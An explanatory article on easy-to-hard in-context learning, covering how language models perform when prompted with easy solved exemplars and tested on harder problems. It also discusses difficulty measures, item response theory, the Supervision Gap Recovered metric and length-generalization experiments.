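# Easy-to-hard in-context learning: solving problems harder than the examples in the prompt

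## Easy examples in the prompt, harder problems in the test

In an easy-to-hard in-context learning experiment, researchers put a few easy solved problems in a language model's prompt, then give it harder problems of the same kind. The share it gets right indicates how far it can go beyond the examples. Researchers have run the experiment on word puzzles, planning problems, exam questions and competition mathematics.

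A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by continuing the text that contains it, called the prompt. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on examples of a particular task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Using OpenAI's model GPT-3, they popularised in-context learning (ICL), which needs far fewer examples and leaves the weights unchanged. In ICL, the prompt contains solved examples, called exemplars, followed by the new problem, and the model continues from there. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 exemplars. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction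 but no exemplars.

An exemplar can consist of a problem and its answer, or it can include the working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the version with working: each exemplar holds a problem, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, and then the answer. The model's output then usually takes the same form, steps first and answer last. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, write this as

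$$(C', y') = \mathrm{LLM}\big(x' \mid [(x_1, C_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, C_n, y_n)]\big)$$

where each exemplar is a problem $x_i$ with its reasoning $C_i$ and answer $y_i$, and the model produces reasoning $C'$ and an answer $y'$ for the new problem $x'$. Without the $C$ terms the formula describes ordinary ICL. The easy-to-hard experiment adds one restriction to either version: on some measure of difficulty, every $x_i$ is easier than $x'$.

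Although "learning" suggests that a model picks up a new task from the prompt, Brown and colleagues meant the word to be neutral on whether the model does this or recognises a task from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing ICL as a way to activate knowledge the model already has.

### A worked case

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task that needs no expertise. The model is given a list of words and must join the last letters of each. Their prompt has two examples, "think, machine", which gives "ke", and "think, machine, learning", which gives "keg". In the chain-of-thought version, the first example states that the last letter of "think" is "k", that the last letter of "machine" is "e", and that joining them gives "ke". The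 second does the same for three words. The test lists range from four to twelve words.

Suppose the test list is "river, candle, stone, garden, window, paper, silver, market, yellow, bridge, winter, forest". The right answer is "reenwrrtwert". The two exemplars show much of what the model needs to produce it: which letter to take from each word, what order to take the letters in, that the result has no spaces or commas, and how to word each step.

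The exemplars also leave gaps. A rule that uses only the first three words of any list fits both exemplars, and nothing in the prompt excludes it. No letter occurs twice in "ke" or "keg", so the exemplars don't show whether to keep both copies of the "e" from "candle" and "stone". The largest gap is perhaps in the joining step. The exemplars join two or three letters in a single sentence, but the test list requires joining twelve that way or doing it in parts, which the exemplars don't demonstrate. A human reader fills these gaps without noticing because the intended rule, "join the last letters, however many there are", is obvious, while a model has to rely on its training to fill them.

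Removing the working from the examples widens the gaps between them and the test problem. The model has to infer the rule from two lists and two short strings of letters, then write all twelve letters without any intermediate text. Zhou and colleagues also ran this version, as a standard few-shot baseline, so the effect of the written steps can be separated from that of the answers alone.

### The conditions

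A score on twelve-word lists means little by itself. It acquires a meaning when the experimenter gives the same model the same test problems under other prompts. For the last-letter task a full set would look like this:

| Condition | What the prompt contains before the twelve-word list |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | An instruction to join the last letters |
| Easy exemplars (easy-to-hard ICL) | Solved lists of two and three words |
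| Hard exemplars (hard ICL) | Solved lists of twelve words |
| Exemplars of all levels | Solved lists of various lengths, from two words to twelve |

The difference in performance between easy exemplars and zero-shot measures the whole benefit of having exemplars, which can be trivial. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot prompts are sometimes unfairly hard, since even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records cannot know which columns it should have. An exemplar removes that doubt even if it doesn't show how to solve the problem. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore added a control prompt with trivially simple questions in the same multiple-choice or yes/no layout as the test. If this prompt helps as much as real easy exemplars, the gain comes from the layout.

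The wording of the zero-shot prompt also affects the comparison. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Hase and colleagues told the model to think step by step and gave it a numbered template to fill in. A comparison with that baseline measures what exemplars add to an instruction to reason, which is less than what they add to a bare question. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, raise the same issue in every task. They write out steps even without exemplars, so the presence of steps can't be attributed to the exemplars.

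The comparison with hard exemplars shows how much of a model's loss of accuracy on harder problems is due to the easy exemplars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned the last-letter method correctly but makes a mistake on 3 per cent of words, independently each time. It solves $0.97^3$, or about 91 per cent, of three-word lists, and $0.97^{12}$, or about 69 per cent, of twelve-word lists. The score falls because longer lists give more chances for a mistake, but with results from easy exemplars alone, the fall could be misread as a failure to extrapolate. Testing with twelve-word exemplars would reveal the real cause, because the score would stay near 69 per cent.

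Hase and colleagues treat the hard-exemplar score as an upper bound and the zero-shot score as a lower bound, and combine them with the easy-exemplar score in a single ratio, the Supervision Gap Recovered. The upper bound is expected rather than proven, so hard exemplars may not always do best. Hard exemplars also differ from easy ones in how much they demonstrate, which complicates the comparison. A twelve-word exemplar with its working is longer than a three-word one and shows four times as many letter-taking steps.

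A prompt with exemplars of all difficulty levels is probably what a person would write if they had plenty of solved problems. Comparing it with a prompt of only easy exemplars shows how much the lack of harder ones hurts performance, and comparing it with a prompt of only hard exemplars shows whether including a few easy ones helps.

Another useful check is to test the model on problems as easy as the examples. In an early form of the last-letter experiment, Wei and colleagues used two-word names as examples and tested the model on names of two, three and four words. If a model fails on two-word names after seeing two-word examples, its failure on longer names is not evidence about its ability to extrapolate. They acknowledged that the two-word test is a toy task, because the model only has to repeat the demonstrated steps with new words.

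*NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of 900 algorithmic questions at ten levels of difficulty, varies the difficulty of the examples relative to the test questions to distinguish learning from copying. Its hypothesis is that a model that has learned the skill should cope across the levels, while one that copies the examples should do worse when the difficulty changes. But doing worse is weak evidence of copying, because the model with the 3 per cent slip rate also does worse even though it has the skill.

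These comparisons mean little if other things change between prompts. Hase and colleagues kept the number of exemplars fixed within each dataset, at ten or eight, and repeated each experiment with five random draws because the choice of exemplars can change the score. The order of the exemplars can also change it, and Chung and colleagues measured that effect by shuffling the same set five ways.

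### Where the question came from

Zhou and colleagues made this problem a topic in prompting research. Chain-of-thought prompting was only months old and had already had a string of successes when they pointed out that it tends to do poorly on test problems harder than the exemplars. They described this as a problem of easy-to-hard generalization. To address it, they proposed least-to-most prompting, which has the model split a problem into subproblems and solve them in order. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already used the phrase in the title of a 2021 paper about recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network, which they trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones.

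The condition got its name two years later, when Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) listed "Easy-to-Hard ICL" among their baselines in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They defined it as a model with exemplars from easy problems in its prompt, and cited Zhou and colleagues for the idea. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. They also included "Full ICL", with exemplars from all levels, and "Hard ICL", with exemplars from level 5 only. Their main proposal was to train a second model to judge solutions to easy problems and then use it to judge solutions to hard ones.

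The practical motive for using easy examples is that correct solutions to hard problems are expensive, unreliable or missing. Hase and colleagues note that people who hold or are pursuing doctorates err as much as 40 per cent of the time on some specialised physics questions, so whoever collects hard examples pays more for each and gets more wrong ones. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, all but one of which had no solution to demonstrate when they wrote. The motive is weaker for prompting than for training, because a prompt needs perhaps eight or ten worked solutions. Wei and colleagues call the cost of writing that many minimal, while the cost for fine-tuning could be prohibitive. For prompting, the motive therefore applies in full only where nobody can write even a handful. Experimenters cannot test that case directly, because they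 need the right answers to score the results, a limitation that Hase and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark can imitate it by withholding hard solutions that do exist.

### Ordering exemplars and training on easy data

Two related lines of research use the same vocabulary and are easy to confuse with this experiment. One is curriculum ordering, in which the researcher sorts one set of exemplars from easy to hard within the prompt. In *Let's Learn Step by Step*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had human experts rank the exemplars, or ranked them by how low a probability the model assigned to the correct label. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) sorts them by the number of solving steps. Such a prompt may well contain hard exemplars, and the test problem need not be harder than any of them. Curriculum studies compare two orders of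 the same set, whereas easy-to-hard ICL studies compare different sets to see what happens when the hard exemplars are absent.

Training on easy data is closely related to putting easy examples in the prompt, and the literature often discusses the two together. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) defines easy-to-hard generalization as training a model on simpler problems and testing it on more complex ones with the same procedure and representation, such as training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sort each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tune a model on one bin and test it on the others. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights permanently, while examples in a prompt affect the model only as long as they stay there,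 so a result for one method may not hold for the other.

In-context learning results can be hard to identify from the labels that papers use. Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for every way of fitting a model to data, including ICL, so some of the models they describe as finetuned on easy data only received ten easy exemplars, with no change to their weights. Kordi and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier studies, list Sun and colleagues only under reinforcement learning (training by reward), although the paper by Sun and colleagues also contains a prompting experiment.

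## What counts as harder, and how success is scored

Before running an easy-to-hard experiment, a researcher has to choose a measure of difficulty, which defines what makes the examples easier than the test problems, and a way to score the model's answers. Either choice can make the same model look good or bad at solving problems harder than its examples.

### Measures of difficulty

The most direct way to measure difficulty is to count the parts of a problem. In the last-letter task, this is the number of words in the list. For problems based on a graph (a set of points and the links between them), *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* adds up the points and the links. For word problems, researchers usually count the steps in a human-written solution. Hase and colleagues called GSM8K problems easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six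 to eleven. For StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions, they counted the facts a solver must combine. Counting works best on generated tasks, where a program can lengthen a problem without changing anything else about it.

Other measures come from human judgement. ARC, a collection of US school science questions, labels each question by school grade, and Hase and colleagues treated grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. ARC questions also have expert ratings from 1 to 3 and a level on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational research that orders the skills a question requires, from remembering through understanding, applying and analysing to evaluating. Competition problems have difficulty levels set for human contestants, such as the five levels in MATH. If a dataset has no such labels, researchers can use the length of the question or answer instead.

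Difficulty can also be measured by how badly models do on a problem. Hase and colleagues used minimum description length, which counts an item as hard if models give its correct answer a low probability even after training on similar items. They trained each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples, then averaged the probability of the correct answer across these runs. In a variant for prompting, they used the same models without this training. The small models stood in for human supervisors who cannot label the hard problems themselves. Hase and colleagues dropped the measure for GSM8K because the small models did so badly on it.

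These measures often give different results for the same problem. Most of the cases below come from Kordi and colleagues, who sorted problems into ten bins by how well models did on them, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

| Problem | Easy by | Hard by |
|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of twelve words | School grade: a child who can read can do it | Number of elements |
| How many of the 52 other cards lie, on average, between two jokers in a shuffled deck? | Number of steps: take a third of 52 | Competition level (5 out of 5) and model results (bin 8) |
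| What is distinctive about a certain specialised way of depositing thin films? | Model results (bin 0) and, arguably, Bloom's taxonomy, since it asks for recall | Education level (postgraduate) |
| What happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it the way it is already going? | School grade (3rd) | Model results (bin 9) |
| What is a possible harm of damming a river? | Model results (bin 0) | School grade (8th) |

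Hase and colleagues found only fairly low correlations between their measures of difficulty. Yet when they gave Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, randomly chosen exemplars, its accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly every measure. Each measure therefore seems to capture some real aspect of difficulty, though a prompt that is easy by one measure may be quite hard by another.

### Item response theory

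Kordi and colleagues got their bins from item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed to measure students and questions on one scale. They used its simplest form, the Rasch model, with language models in the place of students. Each model has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 50 per cent chance of success on a question of difficulty 1. On a question of difficulty −1, its chance is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent, and on a question of difficulty 3 it is 12 per cent. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

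A program estimates abilities and difficulties, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues took their answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with benchmark results for open models. The answers covered six datasets: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), BBH (mostly short reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Each dataset had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models.

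If every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as a count of how many language models got each one right. The Rasch model also gives a scale with meaningful distances, but the bins depend only on the order. This helps explain why the order was so stable when Kordi and colleagues refitted the Rasch model on random subsets of the language models. Even with a quarter of them, the rank correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.998 (1 means the orderings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other). Accuracy also fell from bin to bin for two Qwen3 models not used in the fitting.

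More elaborate versions of IRT add parameters for guessing, or for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Kordi and colleagues tried several and got odd results. The version with four parameters per question placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale, because parameters other than difficulty could account for the failures.

The simple version also has the drawback of giving each question a single difficulty for all models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models can differ systematically in which questions are easier for them. An easy-to-hard experiment usually tests one model at a time, and a question that most models on a leaderboard get wrong may be easy for the model being tested. This is more likely when that model differs more from those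 on the leaderboard.

Another problem is that an error in the answer key makes a question look extremely hard. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted the same Rasch model to 5,000 models' answers on GSM8K and had a language model propose explanations for what made questions hard. The leading explanations included having to carry intermediate results forward and having to work out a rate before using it. But faulty reference answers had by far the largest effect. The affected questions, about 1 per cent of the test, came out 3.7 units harder than the rest, enough to lower a model's chance of success from 90 per cent to about 18 per cent. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from their hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling, with five bad labels in GSM8K's hardest bin, under 4 per cent of it. Still, when two models of about 70 billion weights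 both miss a third-grade question about a rolling ball, it is worth checking the question for errors.

### How far people and models agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT difficulties with the human measures and found little agreement. The strongest rank correlations were with answer length in MATH (0.56) and the number of steps in GSM8K (0.49). Most others were weak, and some were negative. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier (−0.28).

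They report a correlation of −0.08 between the number of steps and difficulty in MATH. The leaderboard uses only MATH's level 5 problems, so the figure suggests only that, within the hardest level, problems with longer solutions seem to be no harder for models. It doesn't show whether steps predict difficulty across levels 1 to 5, the range that Sun and colleagues used, and it can't test the competition levels themselves. The narrow range probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation, though, since answer length correlated well with difficulty in the same problems.

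In easy-to-hard experiments, human labels can therefore overstate the difficulty gap. If a researcher picks "hard" test questions by school grade, many of them will be easy for the model, and good results on those questions aren't evidence of extrapolation. Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies, including one by Hase and colleagues, overestimated generalization partly for this reason.

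### Training on one difficulty level at a time

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and measured the gain over zero-shot accuracy on each of the other bins. They used seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

The gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance in both directions. Far from the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below the untrained model's zero-shot score. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, for instance, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model improved on neighbouring bins, but its results worsened quickly from the middle bin upwards. Training changed almost nothing on ARC, whereas on GSM8K the Qwen models generalised moderately well to other bins and the Llama models mostly did not.

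Kordi and colleagues got all of these results by fine-tuning, not by putting easy exemplars in a prompt, and there are reasons to doubt that the results transfer to prompting. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already has. In their preparatory work, training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model markedly worse than zero-shot. They had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by the models, which suggests that the style of the training text can do harm whatever its difficulty.

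The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compares several ways of training on small problems and reports that all of them helped on larger ones except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions. Kordi and colleagues used that method, so their results may reflect how the model was trained more than the use of easy data.

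Two details of the experiment also limit what we can conclude from it. Kordi and colleagues left out the results for a model tested on its own training bin, since it had already trained on those questions, so the closest the experiment comes to the hard-exemplar condition is training on an adjacent bin. They also capped each answer at 256 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), or fewer than 200 words, which might be too short for a long solution to a hard problem.

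### From answers to a score

The simplest score is the percentage of hard problems that the model gets right. This score should be compared with what guessing would achieve. Guessing gives 25 per cent on questions with four options and about zero on GSM8K, and always picking the more common answer gives 53.9 per cent on StrategyQA. A score of 55 per cent is therefore barely above the baseline on StrategyQA but well above it on the other two. The test set also has to be hard. Sun and colleagues scored their models on 500 MATH problems from all five levels. MATH contains problems from the five levels in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so if the 500 are representative, about 45 per cent of them are at levels that Sun and colleagues called easy. The overall score on that set therefore mixes extrapolation to harder problems with ordinary performance on easy ones.

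If difficulty is a count, researchers can plot accuracy against problem size and mark the largest exemplar on the axis. The plot shows whether accuracy drops suddenly just past the exemplars or declines gradually, which can't be seen from a single figure. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of training on deduction problems, reduces the curve to one figure, the accuracy on the trained difficulties minus the accuracy on larger ones. This difference can make a weak model look better than a strong one. A model that falls from 30 to 20 per cent has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95 to 70, even though it is less accurate on both the trained difficulties and the larger ones.

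A third option is to subtract the easy-exemplar score from the hard-exemplar score on the same hard problems, which gives the cost of having only easy exemplars, in percentage points. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) of Hase and colleagues sets this cost against what exemplars can achieve in total:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Zero-shot}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Zero-shot}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard problems. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent zero-shot, 57 per cent with easy exemplars and 60 per cent with hard ones. Easy exemplars add 7 points and hard ones add 10, so the SGR is 70 per cent. An SGR of 100 per cent means easy exemplars worked as well as hard ones, and 0 per cent means they worked no better than having no exemplars.

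The ratio becomes unreliable when hard exemplars barely improve on the zero-shot score. If the zero-shot score is 50 per cent and hard exemplars raise it only to 51, SGR is 50 per cent when the score with easy exemplars is 50.5, 200 per cent when it is 52, and −100 per cent when it is 49. Those three scores span only three points, and on a test of 600 questions each score has a standard error of about two points. If hard exemplars add nothing, the ratio is undefined.

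This happens with real data too. For StrategyQA, with 427 hard questions, Hase and colleagues estimated an SGR of 0.72 with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.93, running from below zero to well above one. Their interval for school grades in ARC, with 1,588 hard questions, was only plus or minus 0.10. Their summary range of "70 to 100 per cent" does not show how much the strength of the evidence varies.

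A poor zero-shot score inflates SGR in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent with easy exemplars and 60 per cent with hard ones. If its zero-shot score is 5 per cent, SGR is 45/55, or 82 per cent. If a better instruction lifts the zero-shot score to 45 per cent, SGR is 5/15, or 33 per cent. The gap between easy and hard exemplars is ten points in both cases, but when the zero-shot score is lower, easy exemplars get more credit for things that any exemplar would have supplied, such as the layout of the answer. This matters most on datasets like GSM8K, where Llama-2-70b went from 4.8 per cent zero-shot to 56.2 per cent with eight exemplars drawn from all difficulties. Reasoning models, by contrast, tend to do well without exemplars, which leaves a small denominator and an unstable ratio.

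Sun and colleagues had another reason for reporting plain accuracies rather than SGR or a similar ratio from research on weak models supervising strong ones. Both ratios assume that the condition with better data sets the upper limit on accuracy, but Sun and colleagues found that models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all levels, particularly with reinforcement learning. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on MATH problems with reinforcement learning. After training on levels 1 to 3, it solved 29.0 per cent of level 4 problems, against 12.5 per cent after training on all five levels. The easy-only model stayed ahead when the two training sets were the same size. Results like these push the ratio above 100 per cent, where "gap recovered" no longer makes sense as a description.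 Both findings concern training rather than prompting.

SGR is still informative when hard exemplars clearly help and the zero-shot prompt is a fair one. Calculating it takes three accuracies, so a paper that reports SGR can also report all three, with their margins of error, to let readers check whether those conditions hold.

### The constant-error baseline

As with the 3 per cent slip rate in the last-letter task, some fall in accuracy with length is normal, and to judge a curve one needs to know how much to expect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the standard calculation and its assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before and however long the problem is, and the model never repairs a mistake, so one error spoils the answer. Two steps then both succeed with probability $p \times p$, three with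 $p \times p \times p$, and in general

$$A(n) = p^n$$

where $A(n)$ is the accuracy on problems of $n$ steps. Taking logarithms gives $\ln A(n) = n \ln p$, so on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line. Setting $A(n)$ equal to some success rate $s$ gives the length at which accuracy drops to that rate, $n = \ln s / \ln p$.

| Accuracy per step | Four steps | Twelve steps | Length at which accuracy drops below 50% |
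|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% | 7 |
| 97% | 89% | 69% | 23 |
| 99% | 96% | 89% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 693 |

Small differences in per-step accuracy compound, so two models that are both nearly perfect on short problems can score very differently on long ones, even if both have learned the correct method.

We can also use the formula to check whether the error rate per word stays constant as lists grow. If it does, accuracy on twelve-word lists should be the cube of accuracy on four-word lists, because twelve is three times four. A hypothetical model that solves 80 per cent of the four-word lists should then solve about 51 per cent of the twelve-word ones. Suppose it solves only 30 per cent. Its accuracy per word is $0.8^{1/4}$, or 94.6 per cent, on the short lists and $0.3^{1/12}$, or 90.5 per cent, on the long ones. Because accuracy per word is lower on the longer lists,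 errors accumulating at a constant rate cannot explain the whole drop.

A fall like that shows that the model applies the method less reliably at greater lengths, but not that it never had the method. Sinha and colleagues made this clear by giving models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

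The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, even larger models made more errors in later turns. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. In a related test, with many words to add up in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, managed 2,176 steps at 80 per cent accuracy or better. If the error rate were constant, that would require a rate of about one error in 10,000 steps. A steep curve from an older model that answers directly is therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models.

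A curve that falls more slowly than $p^n$ is harder to interpret. The model may be correcting itself or settling into the task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easier and harder problems produces the same shape. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the lists and gets 10 per cent of the words wrong in the other half. It solves 67 per cent of ten-word lists. The baseline then predicts 45 per cent for twenty-word lists, but the model solves 56 per cent, because most of its successes at that length come from the half without errors. Its error rate per word within each half is the same at both lengths. A mixture of constant error rates can make a curve flatter than the baseline but never steeper, so a steep curve is better evidence than a flat one that the error rate changes with length. The curve can be flat even when the error rate rises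 with length, because the mixture can mask the increase.

Zhao gets around this by running each problem more than once. If each list has a constant error rate per step, the model is as likely to solve a ten-word list in two separate runs as a twenty-word list in one, since both require twenty successful steps. This also holds for a mixture of lists if the runs are independent and the mixture is the same at both lengths. In the example, both figures are 56 per cent. If the model solves ten-word lists in both runs more often than it solves twenty-word lists in one, its error rate increases with length. Most easy-to-hard studies could report this comparison with little extra work.

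The baseline applies only where a problem has steps to count. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) extends it to tasks without clear steps by replacing $n$ with the time a person needs for the task. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. A larger fraction suggests that the risk grows as the task goes on. Exam questions and competition problems rarely fit even this version, because a harder one may need a fact or an idea that no number of easy steps would supply.

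Even on a suitable task, a steep drop in accuracy as problems get longer can be attributed to the easy exemplars only if the same model does better on long problems when given hard exemplars.

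## Longer problems when the examples show every step

In the simplest kind of extrapolation, the procedure stays the same and the problem gets longer. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, describe such a problem as a starting state and a series of changes to it, and define its length as the number of changes. Suppose a coin starts heads up and twenty people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. If a solver writes down which side is up after each person, each step requires only the last side written and the next person's action, so the twentieth step is as easy as the second. Answering without these steps requires combining all twenty actions at once, and exemplars with two people give little practice at that.

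Written steps might also help simply because the model produces more text, and so does more computation, before it answers. Wei and colleagues checked this with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, on problems the same length as the examples in the prompt. It solved 77.5 per cent of two-word last-letter problems and 99.6 per cent of two-person coin problems when it wrote the steps before the answer. When it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it solved 7.2 per cent and 50.7 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent on the coin problems. Writing the steps after the answer did no better. The content of the steps therefore matters, and the steps have to come before the answer.

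The step-by-step method shown in the examples carries over to longer problems only if each step stays the same size as the problem grows. Whether it does depends on how the examples are written.

### Three and four steps after examples with two

Wei and colleagues gave their models examples with two words or two coin-flippers, then tested them on three and four. The models failed on both tasks when the examples left out the steps. When the examples included them, Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM solved nearly all of the two-word problems, 94.8 per cent of the three-word ones and 63.0 per cent of the four-word ones. The 62-billion-weight version solved 59.6 per cent of the three-word problems and 13.4 per cent of the four-word ones. Coin-flip scores also dropped on the longer problems.

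These drops in accuracy are much steeper than a constant error rate would produce. A model that solves 94.8 per cent of three-word lists should solve about 93 per cent of four-word lists if its error rate per word stays constant. The format of the exemplars probably explains part of the difference, since the single sentence that joins the letters gets longer with every added word. The coin exemplars have a similar weakness, because one counting step has to handle all the extra length. They name the people who flipped the coin, count them, and use the count to decide whether the coin is still heads up.

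The wording of the steps can also change accuracy a great deal. Three members of the team each wrote their own steps for the coin exemplars, and LaMDA's accuracy on two-person problems was 99.6, 77.5 or 71.4 per cent depending on whose steps were in the prompt. Those problems were no harder than the exemplars, so a low score on four flips might come mostly from the prompt's wording rather than the problem's length. Four steps is also not very long, and *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) repeated both tasks on GPT-4-Turbo with many more.

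### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks

Anil and colleagues tested problems with up to 20 coin flips and compared prompting with fine-tuning on two tasks. In parity, the model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, which is the coin problem in another form. In variable assignment, the model reads a short Python program in which each line sets a variable to true or false, often by combining other variables, and gives the value of the last variable.

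LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion weights were first fine-tuned on problems and answers, without steps. The parity strings had 10 to 21 digits in training and up to 40 in testing, and the programs had 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in testing. All the models were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on but got worse quickly on longer problems, where the largest model did about as badly as the smallest.

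Two further experiments suggest why. In one, every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was perfect in that range and no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the model had learned to count the 1s all at once and give the right answer for each total, which doesn't work for totals it never saw. In the other, they trained models on programs with shuffled lines. On long programs, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs, so the models trained on intact programs can't have been getting their long-program answers by executing the lines in order.

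Fine-tuning on solutions with written steps, which Anil and colleagues call a scratchpad, also failed on longer problems. Putting a few such solutions in the prompt of a 128-billion-weight LaMDA worked better. A typical prompt had four coin problems with four people each, and the solutions gave each person a numbered entry, such as "After Williams flips, coin turns to tails". Given a problem with 20 people, the model could produce a solution with 20 entries. Anil and colleagues rated the combinations of methods as follows:

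| Method | Accuracy at the lengths shown | Accuracy at greater lengths | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning on written steps | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Answer-only exemplars in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
| Exemplars with written steps in the prompt | Nontrivial | Nontrivial | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain exemplars with written steps | Near perfect | Near perfect on some tasks | Yes |

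The fourth row is the easy-to-hard condition, but it doesn't show how much the tasks differed. Prompting with steps extrapolated well on coin flips but not on variable assignment, even though the variable assignment exemplars also showed every step, copying out the program and noting the new value after each line. Variable assignment may have been harder to extend because each step requires a logical operation on the current values of particular variables, which may be several lines back, while a coin step needs only the previous entry.

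The English phrasing of the coin problem also seems to matter. When Anil and colleagues replaced it with an artificial notation, the prompted model did poorly. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, got a similar result with OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code. When the examples showed parity only as a row of running results, accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the inputs reached about five digits.

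Coin-flip scores also need some caution because two mistakes cancel out. Suppose a model gets the side wrong on 3 per cent of flips, independently each time, and otherwise carries on from whatever it last wrote. It completes 20 flips without a mistake 54 per cent of the time, but its final answer is right 65 per cent of the time. A final-answer score on this task therefore overstates how often the model got every step right.

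### An exemplar that leaves less to guess

Zhou, Nova and colleagues, a different group from the one that proposed least-to-most prompting, thought earlier exemplars failed because they left too much unspecified. In their method, algorithmic prompting, the exemplars show every operation and explain how each value is obtained. They tested it on addition problems with answers of up to 19 digits, using three exemplars (128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145) whose answers have at most five digits.

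In the first exemplar, the prompt turns both numbers into lists of digits, states how long the lists are, and says that each step will remove one digit from the end of each. It then works from right to left:

| Digits remaining | Carry in | Sum | Digit to write | Carry out | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,8] and [3,6,7] | 0 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | (15 − 5)/10 = 1 | [5] |
| [1,2] and [3,6] | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | (9 − 9)/10 = 0 | [9,5] |
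| [1] and [3] | 0 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | (4 − 4)/10 = 0 | [4,9,5] |

The prompt then states that no digits remain and the carry is 0, so the process is complete and the answer is [4,9,5].

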